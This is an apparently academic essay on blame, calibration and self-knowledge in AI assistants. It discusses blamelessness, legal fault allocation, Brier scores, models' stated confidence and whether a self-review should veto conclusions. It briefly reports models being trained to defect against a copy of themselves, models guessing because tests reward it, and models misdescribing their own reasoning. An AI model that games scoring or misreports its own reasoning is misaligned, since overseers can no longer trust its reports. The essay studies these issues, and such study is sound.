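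A more promising condition is that the person blamelessly believes they are complying with the norm, as a teacher might if the school kitchen had mislabelled a curry. But this leads to a regress when the norm concerns belief. Suppose that people ought to believe only what is true. Dana's belief that she puts quiet first is false, so it breaks this norm, and she is blameless for it only if she blamelessly believes that it is true. That second belief is also false, so she needs a third blameless belief to excuse it, and so on without end. Brown suggests that there may be no single account of blamelessness that covers both acts and beliefs, or none we can give before settling what the norm of belief is. Brown also leaves open whether blameless people always have an excuse, or whether some of them did what they ought to have done given their information.

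Calling all these people blameless also hides differences between them. Lasonen-Aarnio discusses a case in *Perspectives and Good Dispositions* in which ten miners are trapped in one of two flooding shafts, and you don't know which. You have only enough sandbags to block one shaft. Blocking the right one saves all ten, blocking the wrong one drowns them all, and blocking neither drowns one. Someone who panics and blocks the wrong shaft may be blameless. But someone who calmly blocks neither deserves credit, even though blocking the right shaft would have been better.

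### The best available dispositions

On Lasonen-Aarnio's explanation, the person who blocks neither shaft chooses in the best way available, because no available way of choosing would reliably pick the right shaft. She calls her general view feasibilism, and *The Prescriptive and the Hypological* applies it to belief. A disposition, as she uses the term, is a way of making choices or forming beliefs. She assesses a disposition by how it would perform across a range of relevant cases, compared with the alternatives that the agent could feasibly have and use in that situation. A belief is reasonable if it comes from a disposition that is among the best feasible ones at producing knowledge.

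Suppose that knowledge scores 1, a false belief scores −1 and suspending judgement scores 0. An agent could answer questions about its own decisions in three ways, which perform as follows across ten relevant cases:

| Disposition | Knows | Suspends judgement | Believes falsely | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust its own impression | 6 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Never form a view | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Test itself first | 7 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

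If the agent has no way to test itself, trusting its impression is the best it can do, and even the four false beliefs are reasonable. If it can test itself, relying on untested impressions is no longer the best it can do. Refusing to form a view is never best in this example, although it guarantees that the agent won't believe anything it doesn't know. Lasonen-Aarnio makes the same criticism of sceptics who suspend judgement about ordinary matters they could easily know.

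She also holds that credit and blame for a belief depend on the quality of the disposition behind it. Since a bad disposition sometimes produces a good result, a person can be to blame for a belief that breaks no norm. Suppose Dana does put quiet first, but believes that she does only because she read it in her horoscope. If the norm is to believe what is true, she complies with it. Her belief might even fit her evidence, if the horoscope happened to match a log she had never read closely. She is still open to blame, because she has a far better way of finding out.

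One could avoid this conclusion by adding a norm against believing anything unreasonable, which Dana would break. Lasonen-Aarnio thinks this norm is unnecessary. When a person's evidence is badly misleading, the reasonable belief may be false, and they could not satisfy both this norm and one requiring knowledge. She prefers to say that reasonableness bears on praise and blame without being a further requirement.

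The conclusion also applies to actions. Beatrix shoots Bill out of hatred for men, unaware that he is on his way to murder her children and that nothing else would stop him. On some views of self-defence and the defence of others, the shooting is permissible, but she is surely to blame for it. The letting agent who recommended a quiet flat only because the listings had been switched is a milder case.

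Lasonen-Aarnio also accepts that people can deserve praise for something that breaks a norm. For example, victims of a deceiving demon may deserve praise for false beliefs that they formed well. Jantsch (2026), in *The Prescriptive and the Hypological*, agrees with her about blame but not about praise. Jantsch holds that an agent deserves praise for an act only if the agent's sensitivity to what makes it right helps explain why it succeeded, and a wrong act has no success to explain. Jantsch would still praise the victims' dispositions or character, so the two philosophers disagree only about whether the victims' beliefs deserve praise too.

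### When a designer controls what is available

For Lasonen-Aarnio, feasibility depends roughly on human cognitive limits, which nobody chose or can do much about. An AI system's limits are different because a developer can change them. If the developer gives the flat-picking assistant a tool for testing itself, trusting its own impression is no longer the best disposition available to it. A self-description that was reasonable before the assistant had the tool can then become unreasonable, even if the assistant arrives at it in the same way.

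The assistant's alternatives should be those open to the model with the tools it has at the time. If they included everything a developer could build, the assistant would fall short of dispositions it had no means of using. The developer's alternatives include building a better model. If the assistant does as well as it can and still misleads clients because nobody gave it a log, its self-report is reasonable, and any deficient disposition is the developer's.

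The origin of a disposition may also affect blame. Lasonen-Aarnio suggests that people may not be to blame for beliefs caused by a psychiatric disorder or, in some cases, by growing up in a closed fundamentalist community. A developer has more control over a model's training than such a community has over a child. If upbringing can exempt the child from blame, training could plausibly exempt the model, even when its dispositions are poor by any standard. But people don't choose an ordinary upbringing either, and they are still to blame for many things, so lack of choice alone cannot explain the exemption.

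### Whether an AI system can be to blame

Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, argue that people have some reason to extend their practice of blaming to AI systems. They consider only systems that represent how things are, have goals, and act on both, as they assume many existing systems do. Meeting these conditions doesn't settle whether to blame a system, since toddlers and many animals meet them too. They therefore ask what blame does for people, and whether it could do the same when its target is a machine.

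Altehenger and Menges argue that people have a reason to blame AI systems if blaming them would still have enough of blame's valuable effects, such as changing how its target behaves in future. Other considerations could outweigh this reason. Their argument doesn't rely on retribution, because they doubt that harming the guilty is good in itself and don't see how blame could harm a system that feels no pain. They treat whether such systems are blameworthy as a separate question, so it could make sense to blame a system that didn't deserve it.

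The argument from changing behaviour is weaker for the flat-picking assistant than for a person. A client who tells it off may get a better recommendation later in the conversation, but the assistant keeps no record, so it will show the same preference for daylight to the next client. Any lasting effect of the complaint will probably be on the developer, who would have to retrain the assistant to remove the preference and would need measurements of the error more than anyone's indignation.

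Other writers deny that language models are the right kind of thing to blame. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that an agent is morally responsible for an action only if it can commit itself to the action and regard it as its own, which requires thoughts that mean something to the agent itself. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is malfunctioning, not mistaken, because its reading means something only to the people who use it. Keshet thinks the same is true of a language model's output. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, likewise describe language models as systems that complete statistical patterns and form no beliefs. They think models lack human abilities such as metacognition, the monitoring of one's own confidence and errors.

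Some of the evidence for these views is out of date or too sweeping. Keshet says that models learn by predicting the next word in existing text and that their own sampled outputs play no part in training. But the researchers who taught Kimi K2.6 to defect against its copy did so by reinforcing some of its sampled answers over others. Experiments by Lindsey and by Atkinson and colleagues also show that some self-reports depend on the internal states they describe, which looks like a rudimentary form of metacognition. None of this shows that a model's words mean anything to it or that it stands behind them. Keshet's central claim has not been refuted, largely because no experiment has tested it.

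Several writers propose judging models' statements without first settling what kind of thing a model is. According to *The Polite Liar* (2025), a model that announces a delivery date without access to tracking data makes an unjustified assertion, whether or not it has any beliefs. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) similarly separates the question of whether models are real believers from whether explicit norms should govern how they weigh evidence and express confidence. This approach is also compatible with denying that models are responsible for anything. On the account in *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), people hold a model's outputs to standards, but the model has no standing as a participant in that practice.

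The approach also works when a model contradicts itself. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) considers a model that reports a security flaw and then, in response to a different prompt, says that its analysis doesn't justify the report. The two outputs may come from separate processes rather than from one agent with conflicting beliefs, but the system's developers still have to decide how it should resolve the conflict.

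Using this method, a judge can say that "I put quiet first" is false, that the assistant had no adequate basis for saying it, and that clients shouldn't trust similar statements. The judge can't use the method to identify who, if anyone, should answer for the harm.

### Developers, deployers and users

Under American tort law, only a person or company can be held liable for harm, so an AI system cannot be a defendant. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested what happens when people blame one anyway. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four cases, which included a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice and an accidental loss of data. The participants divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI system, the person who used it and the system itself. The researchers then explained that the system couldn't legally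 be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

At first, 36% of participants assigned some fault to the system. When they had to reassign that fault, some of it went to the victim or the user instead of the company in 27% to 73% of cases, depending on how the researchers measured it. This matters because in some American states, victims who are partly at fault receive less compensation or none. It is also a practical drawback of blaming machines that Altehenger and Menges' argument has to outweigh.

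Nguyen and colleagues suggest a narrow legal remedy. If a company or user fails to take reasonable care with generative AI, any one defendant at fault should be liable for all the compensation the victim is due. Suppose a victim with a $100,000 loss is 1% at fault, a company 1% and a penniless user 98%. The victim could then collect $99,000 from the company.

The researchers compared the parties' faults using a psychological model of blame developed by Bertram Malle and colleagues. In this model, blame for unintentional harm depends on whether someone had an obligation to prevent the harm and whether they were able to. The flat-picking assistant's developer meets both conditions. A company that sells an assistant to advise people on where to live ought to find out how it advises them. The company can also check the assistant's description of itself against its measured weights, which the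 assistant couldn't do.

Whether the developer has an excuse depends on what its staff knew. Even Rosen and Zimmerman would blame an engineer who believed it was wrong to release the assistant without this test but did so anyway. If the staff knew only that the self-description might be false, they would still meet Guerrero's condition for blame. If the possibility never occurred to them, capacitarians would say it should have, since by 2026 several published studies had shown how often models misdescribe themselves. Harman and Weatherson would ask whether omitting the test showed indifference to the clients.

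Knowledge in a company is often divided. One engineer may know that nobody has tested the assistant's self-description, while only the sales team knows that clients will rely on it. Both may have acted without believing they were doing anything wrong, so Rosen and Zimmerman's view could excuse everyone in the company, even though together they had all the relevant information. That is a good reason not to apply their strict test to organisations. A capacitarian can instead ask whether the company had the means to bring the information together, which companies usually have.

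The letting agency that deploys the assistant may share the blame, because it knows what its clients ask for and may hold the only complete log of recommendations. A relocation firm that sends a hundred employees to the assistant is a user, but it can compare their recommendations with the assistant's claims. If it repeats "puts quiet first" in its own brochure without making that comparison, it has failed to make a check it could easily have made.

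The nurse is in a much weaker position because she sees only one recommendation and one sentence of explanation. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that showing users only a model's text is a design choice, and that it is technically possible to show more, such as how probable the model rated each word. Word probabilities wouldn't reveal the assistant's preference for daylight, but a published comparison of its stated and measured weights would. If the nurse had read one and ignored it, she would bear some responsibility for trusting the assistant. A general warning that the assistant can make mistakes shifts much less of the responsibility to her, because she couldn't learn from it that the assistant puts daylight first.

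## Scoring an agent's confidence about itself

No single case can show that an assistant was wrong to say "I'm 90% sure that daylight didn't affect my choice", because a false claim can still deserve high confidence. A judge has to collect many such claims and compare the assistant's stated confidence with the fraction that are true.

Suppose three assistants each make 200 claims of the form "this factor did not affect my choice". The judge reruns their choices with each factor changed and finds that 120 of each assistant's claims are true. Assistant A assigns 90% confidence to every claim, and Assistant B assigns 60% to every claim. Assistant C assigns 90% to 100 claims, of which 90 are true, and 30% to the other 100, of which 30 are true.

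Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches how often its claims are true, so a calibrated agent's 70% claims are true 70% of the time. B and C are perfectly calibrated, and A is overconfident. Discrimination is the degree to which an agent gives higher confidence to its true claims than to its false ones. One measure, which Orgad and colleagues used for their classifier, is the chance that a random true claim gets more confidence than a random false one, counting ties as half. C scores 81%. A and B each give all their claims the same confidence, so they score 50%, the same as guessing.

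The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between confidence and truth, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better, and an agent that gives every claim 50% scores 0.25.

| System | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| A | (120 × 0.1² + 80 × 0.9²) / 200 | 0.33 |
| B | (120 × 0.4² + 80 × 0.6²) / 200 | 0.24 |
| C | (90 × 0.1² + 10 × 0.9² + 30 × 0.7² + 70 × 0.3²) / 200 | 0.15 |

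B beats A by 0.09 because it is calibrated, and C beats B by another 0.09 because it can also tell which of its claims are more likely to be true. B needs to know only that about 60% of such claims are true, which it could have read in an article about language models, and nothing specific to itself. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) makes the same point about a weather forecaster who always announces the long-run frequency of rain.

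The difference matters to a client who relies only on claims with at least 80% confidence. That client would rely on all 200 of A's claims, 80 of which are false; none of B's; and 100 of C's, 10 of which are false.

Even C may have no special knowledge of itself. Perhaps it gave 90% confidence to claims about street names, which sway hardly anyone, and 30% to claims about rent and daylight. An outsider could do the same, so the judge should check whether other models' confidence in C's claims also scores 0.15. It might, since the models in *Strangers to Themselves* predicted their own behaviour no better than other models predicted it.

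### Calibration from outside

A developer could turn A into B by replacing every "90%" with "60%" before the client sees it, and A would not need to know. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, made a subtler correction to GPT-4o's confidence in its answers to multiple-choice questions. They divided the model's internal scores for the options by 4.1 before converting them into probabilities. They chose this constant using 1,000 separate questions, so that the probabilities would match the model's accuracy as closely as possible. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was then under five percentage points. This kind of correction does not change discrimination, because it leaves the answers in the same order of confidence. It could not turn B into C, since all of B's numbers are the same.

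Training can also produce calibration. In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text and loses points for giving low probability to what comes next. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that if a model's probabilities were systematically too high for some class of outputs, lowering them would improve its score, so training tends to remove the mismatch. This stage does not require the model to have any view of its own reliability. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after this stage and less so after the reinforcement learning that followed.

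Calibration is an externalist virtue, since an agent can be well calibrated without being able to tell that it is. Reliabilists about ordinary belief can count how often a process gets things right, but degrees of belief need a different test, because 60% confidence is neither true nor false. Frank Ramsey suggested one in 1926. If someone always has the same confidence that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome, the best confidence to have is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. A reliabilist can turn this into a theory of justification, on which 60% confidence is justified if the process behind it yields 60% confidence in claims that are true 60% of the time. In 2015, Jeff Dunn defended calibration as the measure of reliability for degrees of belief. The Brier score would be a poor substitute, since someone who gives heads 50% on every toss of a fair coin scores 0.25, where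 0 is perfect, but could hardly be more reliable.

B's 60% is justified by this test over all 200 claims. But in the group that C rates highly, 90% of the claims are true, and in the other group 30% are. If the relevant process is "judging claims about street names", B is badly underconfident. Reliabilists about ordinary belief also have to say how broadly to describe a process. They could count only the groups that the agent can tell apart, but that would bring the agent's perspective back into the theory.

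Internalists object to the theory itself. Suppose the developer secretly changes A so that it finds itself 60% sure of each claim instead of 90%, with no idea why. Its confidence is now calibrated, but an access internalist will say that it is no better justified, because A can't become aware of anything that favours the new figure. A is then like Norman the clairvoyant. Similarly, a copy of C that is fed misleading information about its choices is like the demon's victim. Most of its 90% claims may be false, but an internalist will say that its confidence is as well justified as C's, provided that everything seems the same to both.

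*The calibration question* (1984) raises a different objection, that long-run frequencies have no bearing on whether someone has assigned the right probability to a particular event. It treats calibration as a property of a person's whole body of opinion and defines it so that every coherent body of opinion is calibrated. On this definition, A could be calibrated as long as its probabilities are coherent, which would not help a client misled by 80 of its claims.

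### Matching confidence to expected reliability

An agent that cannot inspect its own weighting may still have evidence about how often agents like it are right. One view is that its confidence in a conclusion should equal its expected reliability on questions of that kind. The philosopher Roger White discussed such a rule critically in 2009. Under this rule, an assistant that expects 60% of its claims about itself to be true would be 60% confident in each, as B is. Most people already treat instruments this way, trusting a thermometer only as much as its record warrants. The rule also offers a way to handle higher-order evidence, such as a pilot's evidence that thin air may be impairing her reasoning.

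The rule can waste information. If C gave every claim 60%, its Brier score would rise from 0.15 to 0.24. C could instead consider its reliability for each kind of claim separately, and expect to be right 90% of the time about some and 30% about others. But it is unclear how finely to divide the claims, because the narrowest class contains only the present claim and so has no record.

The rule also seems to reward bad reasoning. Suppose two assistants that have each been right 80% of the time read the same log. One correctly concludes that daylight affected its choices, and the other misreads the log and concludes that it didn't. Under the rule, each should be 80% confident in its own conclusion, although the log supports only the first. In 2015 Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz defended a version that avoids this by applying the agent's expected reliability to the conclusion its evidence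 supports. The second assistant should then be 80% confident that daylight did affect its choices, but it can't follow this advice unless it notices that it has misread the log.

*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* argues that overall reliability can also mislead when two judgements conflict. Suppose an assistant reaches 100 conclusions and then checks each one. In 85 cases the check agrees with the conclusion, and both are right. In the other 15 they disagree, and the check is right in only five. The check is right 90% of the time overall, but only a third of the time when it disagrees with the conclusion. An assistant that gave the check 90% confidence in those 15 cases would be relying on a record made up mostly of cases where the two agreed.

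Finally, expected reliability may differ from actual reliability. If a developer told System A that 90% of its claims about itself were true, and A had no reason to doubt this, A followed the rule perfectly and was still badly miscalibrated. The rule therefore assesses how an agent handles its information, which makes it more acceptable to internalists than Ramsey's test.

### Expecting to be calibrated

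Dawid proved that agents who reason in the standard Bayesian way always expect their forecasts to be calibrated. He considers a forecaster who announces each day the probability of rain the next day, having seen the outcomes of all her earlier forecasts. A judge picks out days by any rule that uses only information available when she made the forecast, such as "forecasts near 30%" or "days after rain". If her probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability, she must be certain that as long as the rule keeps picking out days, the gap between her average forecast for those days and the proportion that are rainy will shrink toward zero.

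Each day's outcome is 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. Given everything she knows, a forecaster must expect the difference between outcome and forecast to average zero, because if she expected it to be positive, she would already have raised the forecast. So she expects the differences to cancel out over a long run.

Strangely, Dawid concludes from this that a forecaster who uses her record to recalibrate her own forecasts is incoherent. Suppose it rained on only 20% of the many days to which she gave 30%. It seems sensible for her to say 20% next time she is inclined to say 30%, but she already knew her record when she arrived at her latest 30%, so that forecast should already reflect it. Dawid sees this result as a problem for the theory of coherence, because no realistic forecaster would have such faith in herself. Someone else who uses her forecasts can correct them without being incoherent.

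Her faith may be misplaced. In *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, Oakes (1985) showed that no forecaster can be guaranteed to be calibrated whatever happens. He imagined that the chance of rain depends on the forecast. If the forecast is 50% or less, the actual chance is 50 percentage points higher, so a forecast of 30% means an 80% chance of rain. If the forecast is above 50%, the actual chance is 100% minus the forecast, so a forecast of 70% means a 30% chance. No forecast therefore matches the chance it produces.

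Mark Schervish showed in 1985 that every forecasting method fails on uncountably many possible sequences of outcomes. *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (Belot 2013) strengthened the result by showing that the sequences on which a method fails are typical in a topological sense. Topologically typical sequences need not be probable, and a coherent forecaster gives these a total probability of zero. Belot thinks that the forecaster's certainty that it won't fail casts doubt on the link between Bayesianism and rationality. Schervish was more relaxed. In a comment quoted in *Difference of calibration and forecast with examples*, a thread on a statistics forum, he says that the purpose of induction is to learn what we can from what nature has done, not to eventually be able to determine what it will do next.

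The flat-picking assistant differs from Dawid's forecaster because nobody tells it which of its claims about itself were true. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, reviewed theorems showing that, without feedback, a coherent agent expects to be calibrated on a set of similar events only if it regards them as independent. Claims about oneself are rarely independent, since an agent with a false picture of itself will tend to be wrong about many things at once. Suppose an assistant thinks it equally likely that 90% of its claims about itself are true and that only 30% are. It should give each claim a probability of 60%, the average of the two. But it can also be sure that it is miscalibrated, since the true rate is either 90% or 30%. An agent without feedback can therefore be coherent and still doubt its own calibration.

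Dawid's result also assumes that the forecaster can tell what information she has. Suppose a noise survey calls a flat quiet, but half of such surveys are forgeries that conceal a noisy flat. Some externalists hold that a genuine survey gives the assistant the evidence that the flat is quiet, so it should be certain, while a forged one gives it only the evidence that a survey calls the flat quiet, so it should be 50% sure. The assistant will then be 50% sure that a flat is quiet only when it is noisy, and it can foresee this. Zendejas Medina (2023), in *Just as Planned*, describes a similar case in which an agent either sees her hand or is deceived by a demon. Gallow notes that an agent who updates by the standard Bayesian rule in such cases could arrange to become more confident of something whether or not it is true. He proposes a different rule, which has the highest expected accuracy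 among those the agent can actually use.

### When miscalibration is a fault

Suppose A has a false but credible report from its developer that 90% of its claims about itself are true, and no way to check it. Externalists will say that A's confidence is unjustified, though A may have an excuse. Internalists can say that the information A had justifies its confidence. Neither has grounds to blame A. A is like Fred, who tried to support the more effective charity and failed. Since no method guarantees calibration, even a conscientious agent can have bad luck and break a norm that requires it to be calibrated.

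The verdict changes if A has read research on how often models misdescribe themselves. A can then tell that 90% confidence is too high for all of its claims, even though it still can't tell which are false. Lasonen-Aarnio holds that reasonable beliefs come from the best dispositions available. On that view, A's confidence is unreasonable because A could easily have done as well as B. B would be harder to fault for doing worse than C if nothing available to B distinguishes its true claims from its false ones.

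The developer can correct A's average overconfidence by scoring a sample of A's claims, even if A cannot detect the problem. To improve discrimination, A also needs information that distinguishes one claim from another, such as a log of its choices.

### What a model's stated confidence tracks

Most research on models' confidence concerns facts about the world. It also bears on self-knowledge, because "I'm 70% sure" is a report about the model's own state, and researchers can check whether the model's behavior matches that report.

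Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, checked this in three settings. Models judged whether patients had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. Smolin and Wilder asked 16 questions about each of 500 cases per setting. One asked for a numerical probability, two for rougher judgements of likelihood, and 13 for decisions, such as whether to test the patient. They then looked for a single hidden number for each case that would explain all 16 answers, and they interpret this number as the model's degree of belief.

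For the most capable models, a number inferred from some answers predicted the others, ranking pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. One stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. So the best models' stated probabilities fairly closely match the beliefs behind their choices. Weaker models' stated probabilities were less predictive of their choices.

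Smolin and Wilder also put the same decision to the models in different ways. A model might be told to act if the probability was above 33%, told to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that gained two points if it won and lost one if it didn't. These instructions are equivalent for an agent that maximises expected points. The strongest model treated them nearly alike. Weaker models often needed a higher probability before betting, so their choices could reflect a stable belief without matching the probability they stated or the rule they were supposed to apply.

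In a further test, two models reasoned about a case several times, giving a probability after each round of reasoning. About half the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from differences in the reasoning it had just written. A stated probability may therefore describe the model's confidence in only one run, and that confidence may differ in another.

A model's stated confidence can predict its behaviour without being a good guide to whether it is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer questions and rate their confidence, then decide, in a second step they hadn't known about, whether to give a user the answer or say "I don't know". In four models without extended reasoning, the ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right. On one rating scale, they scored only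 0.53 to 0.65 at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance. The probabilities the models assigned to the answer options scored 0.62 to 0.80. When Kumaran removed the part of the ratings that overlapped with those probabilities, the remainder still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer, but it predicted correctness hardly better than chance. The ratings of four reasoning models also tracked commitment more closely than correctness.

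If this also applies to an assistant's claims about itself, "I'm 90% sure that I put quiet first" may be an accurate sign that the assistant would stand by the claim but a poor guide to whether it is true.

The earlier experiments by Kumaran and colleagues show that low confidence can cause a model to abstain. They identified a pattern of activity in the model Gemma 3 27B that distinguished high from low confidence, then strengthened or weakened it. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions at the lowest setting and 7.0% at the highest. As the share of questions it answered rose from about a third to nearly all, its accuracy on those questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, so its confidence did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

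*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* seems to point the other way. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models that a correct answer earned one point, abstaining earned nothing and a wrong answer cost a penalty. If the penalty is λ points, answering pays only when confidence is at least

λ / (1 + λ)

which is 50% for a penalty of 1, about 91% for 10 and 99% for 100. The researchers raised the penalty from 0.1 to 100, but the models went on answering nearly everything. Telling them to use their confidence to decide made almost no difference. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of questions, GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence was 67% at penalties of 10 or more, so it should usually have abstained.

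Wang and colleagues then applied the formula to the models' stated confidence and used the result to override their decisions. All ten lost fewer points on that exam, which the researchers take as evidence that the models had useful information about their uncertainty and failed to act on it. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because all ten still had negative scores at high penalties, and never answering would have scored higher at those penalties. The models' stated confidence was also badly wrong, with Brier scores on the exam ranging from 0.33 to 0.79, all worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time.

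Differences in the instructions probably explain part of the conflict with Kumaran and colleagues' results. They either warned their models that some questions might have no correct answer or gave them an explicit confidence threshold, while Wang and colleagues' models had to work out the threshold from the penalty. Wording mattered even with an explicit threshold. Gemma 3 27B hardly ever abstained under the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of only about 46%, so it used its confidence but was far too cautious. A model's confidence can therefore influence what it does even if it doesn't apply the rule it was given.

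### When the test rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess partly because tests reward it. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing never loses a point and sometimes earns one. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined marked answers as either right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers who choose models by such scores will favour those that guess. The team made a similar case in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, May 2026).

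"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with one point for a correct answer and zero for abstaining. With a target of 75%, the penalty is three points, so answering improves the expected score only if the model is more than 75% confident. A judge can then check from the answers alone, without asking for probabilities, whether the model abstains at the right times.

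The marking scheme would change the ranking of the three assistants. Suppose A asserts all 200 of its claims, while C asserts the 100 it is 90% sure of and says "I can't tell" about the rest. Right-or-wrong marking gives A 120 points and C 90. C could raise its score to 160 by guessing that the other 100 factors did affect its choices, which would be right 70 times. With a three-point penalty for each wrong claim, A scores 120 − 240 = −120 and C scores 90 − 30 = 60. C would now lose 20 points by guessing about the other 100, so it scores higher by honestly saying "I can't tell."

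However, the tests are probably not the whole explanation, because models differ widely in how readily they abstain even though their developers all work in a field full of right-or-wrong tests. When Kumaran and colleagues warned five models that some questions might have no correct answer, four abstained on between 27% and 82% of the questions, and the fifth on only 4%.

Some of that spread may come from how much each model knows, since a model that knows more has less reason to abstain. The rates also don't show whether a model believed its wrong answers or was guessing.

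A judge can find out why a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining by stating a penalty for wrong answers and asking for the model's confidence in each answer. If the model guesses when there is no penalty and abstains when the penalty is high, it was responding sensibly to the test, and the test should change. If it says it is 30% confident and answers anyway despite a nine-point penalty, the fault is in how it acts on its confidence. If it is 95% confident in answers that are right only 40% of the time, it is miscalibrated, and stating a penalty won't be enough to make it abstain when it should.

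## Choosing what to do when an agent's self-assessment and its decisions conflict

An assistant that knows its record is poor may doubt a particular recommendation and make it anyway. Suppose the developer of the flat-picking assistant has it review its reasoning before it answers the client. The assistant picks a flat on Mill Lane as the quietest on the list. When it reviews its reasoning, it finds no particular mistake but concludes that recommendations reached this way are usually badly supported. It still recommends Mill Lane. The developer has to decide whether the review should be able to overrule the recommendation.

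Eno Agolli's *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* is about this choice. In its main example, an agent examines the code of a software library and correctly infers that an attacker could exploit one of its functions. An evaluator with an excellent record then warns that investigations like this one are usually defective. The evaluator doesn't identify an error, and its warning is misleading in this case. The agent's self-assessment, the part that judges whether its conclusions are justified, has good reason to accept the warning and does. But the agent keeps its conclusion, which makes it akratic.

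### Why the conclusion might have to yield

The natural rule is that an agent should give up any conclusion its self-assessment rejects. Agolli calls this rule the veto when a developer builds it into a system. A ban on akrasia doesn't support the veto by itself, because the agent could comply just as well by dropping the self-assessment. Titelbaum would want the agent to do that here, since the agent's reasoning was sound.

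A better argument for the veto is that the agent can't tell which warnings are misleading. Lasonen-Aarnio, in *Dispositional Evaluations and Defeat*, gives the example of climbers, who check their harnesses and knots every time. Checking only after a mistake would save effort, but a climber who could tell when they had made one wouldn't need to check. In a similar example, Lobelia correctly solves a forensic case in a mountain hut, but a doctor wrongly tells her that the altitude is impairing her reasoning. Lasonen-Aarnio thinks no human could be disposed to ignore only the misleading warnings, so the best disposition available is to give way, even though Lobelia may still know who committed the crime if she keeps her belief.

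Agolli illustrates the argument with an agent that has reached 1,000 conclusions and received a warning about each. Nine in ten warnings are right, so 900 of the conclusions are ill-founded, meaning they came from defective reasoning, and 100 are well-founded. Keeping a well-founded conclusion gains a point, keeping an ill-founded one loses a point, and giving one up scores nothing. An agent that gives them all up scores 0, and an agent that keeps them all scores 100 − 900 = −800. If those are the only options, the veto is the better policy.

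### An agent with a better option

Lasonen-Aarnio's claim is about human beings, and software may be able to do better. Suppose the agent's network produces an internal signal in 95% of the well-founded cases and 5% of the ill-founded ones, and the agent keeps a warned conclusion only when the signal is present. It then keeps 95 well-founded conclusions and 45 ill-founded ones, and scores +50. Suppose also that the agent's self-assessment has no access to the signal or to how well the agent's choices about what to keep have turned out.

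Agolli gives the self-assessment some information of its own, such as the result of a quick check on the disputed step. The self-assessment approves a conclusion if the check is favourable and rejects it otherwise.

| Internal signal | Self-assessment's check | Well-founded | Ill-founded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Favourable | 38 | 1 |
| Present | Unfavourable | 57 | 44 |
| Absent | Favourable | 2 | 19 |
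| Absent | Unfavourable | 3 | 836 |

The self-assessment approves 40 well-founded conclusions and rejects 880 ill-founded ones, so it is right 920 times in 1,000. But 838 of those correct judgments are about conclusions that the agent gives up anyway. The veto matters only in the 101 cases where the agent would keep a conclusion that its self-assessment rejects. Of those conclusions, 57 are well-founded and 44 are ill-founded, so enforcing the veto would lower the score from 50 to 37.

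Before letting the review step overrule the flat-picking assistant, the developer therefore needs to know what share of the recommendations the review would overturn are wrong.

The self-assessment is still useful when it shouldn't decide which conclusions the agent keeps. Of the 101 conclusions that the agent keeps despite a negative self-assessment, 44 are ill-founded, compared with only one of the 39 with a positive self-assessment. Suppose the agent also reports its conclusions to other people, with the same points at stake, and can have a report verified for a deduction of 0.2 points, which stops every ill-founded one. Verifying the 101 disputed reports raises their score from 13 to 57 − 20.2 = 36.8. Verifying the other 39 would lower theirs from 37 to 38 − 7.8 = 30.2. So the agent does best if it keeps all 140 conclusions and verifies only the disputed reports. Agolli proposes a similar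 general principle, called Comparative Authority. A negative self-assessment is a reason to examine a conclusion, but the agent should have to withdraw the conclusion only if there is evidence that this improves what it keeps.

### How far the example goes

The result depends on the numbers Agolli chose. If keeping an ill-founded conclusion loses more than about 1.3 times what keeping a well-founded one gains (57 divided by 44), the veto improves the score in the disputed cases. If it loses three times as much, keeping everything the signal marks scores 95 − 135 = −40, which is worse than giving everything up. An assistant that advises on drug doses might well face losses like these. For a security auditor, overlooking a real flaw may be worse than raising a false alarm, and then the case against the veto is stronger than in the example.

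A more serious limitation, which Agolli acknowledges, is that no study has yet measured an internal signal of sound reasoning. The closest evidence is about whether answers are correct. Orgad and colleagues' classifiers could detect a model's errors better than the model could report them. In a 2025 experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, the probability a model assigned to its answer predicted whether it would change that answer after contrary advice. But bad reasoning can reach a true conclusion, and a signal of correctness would favour keeping that conclusion. Nor has anyone shown that a signal of soundness guides a model after a credible warning when the model can't use that signal to assess itself.

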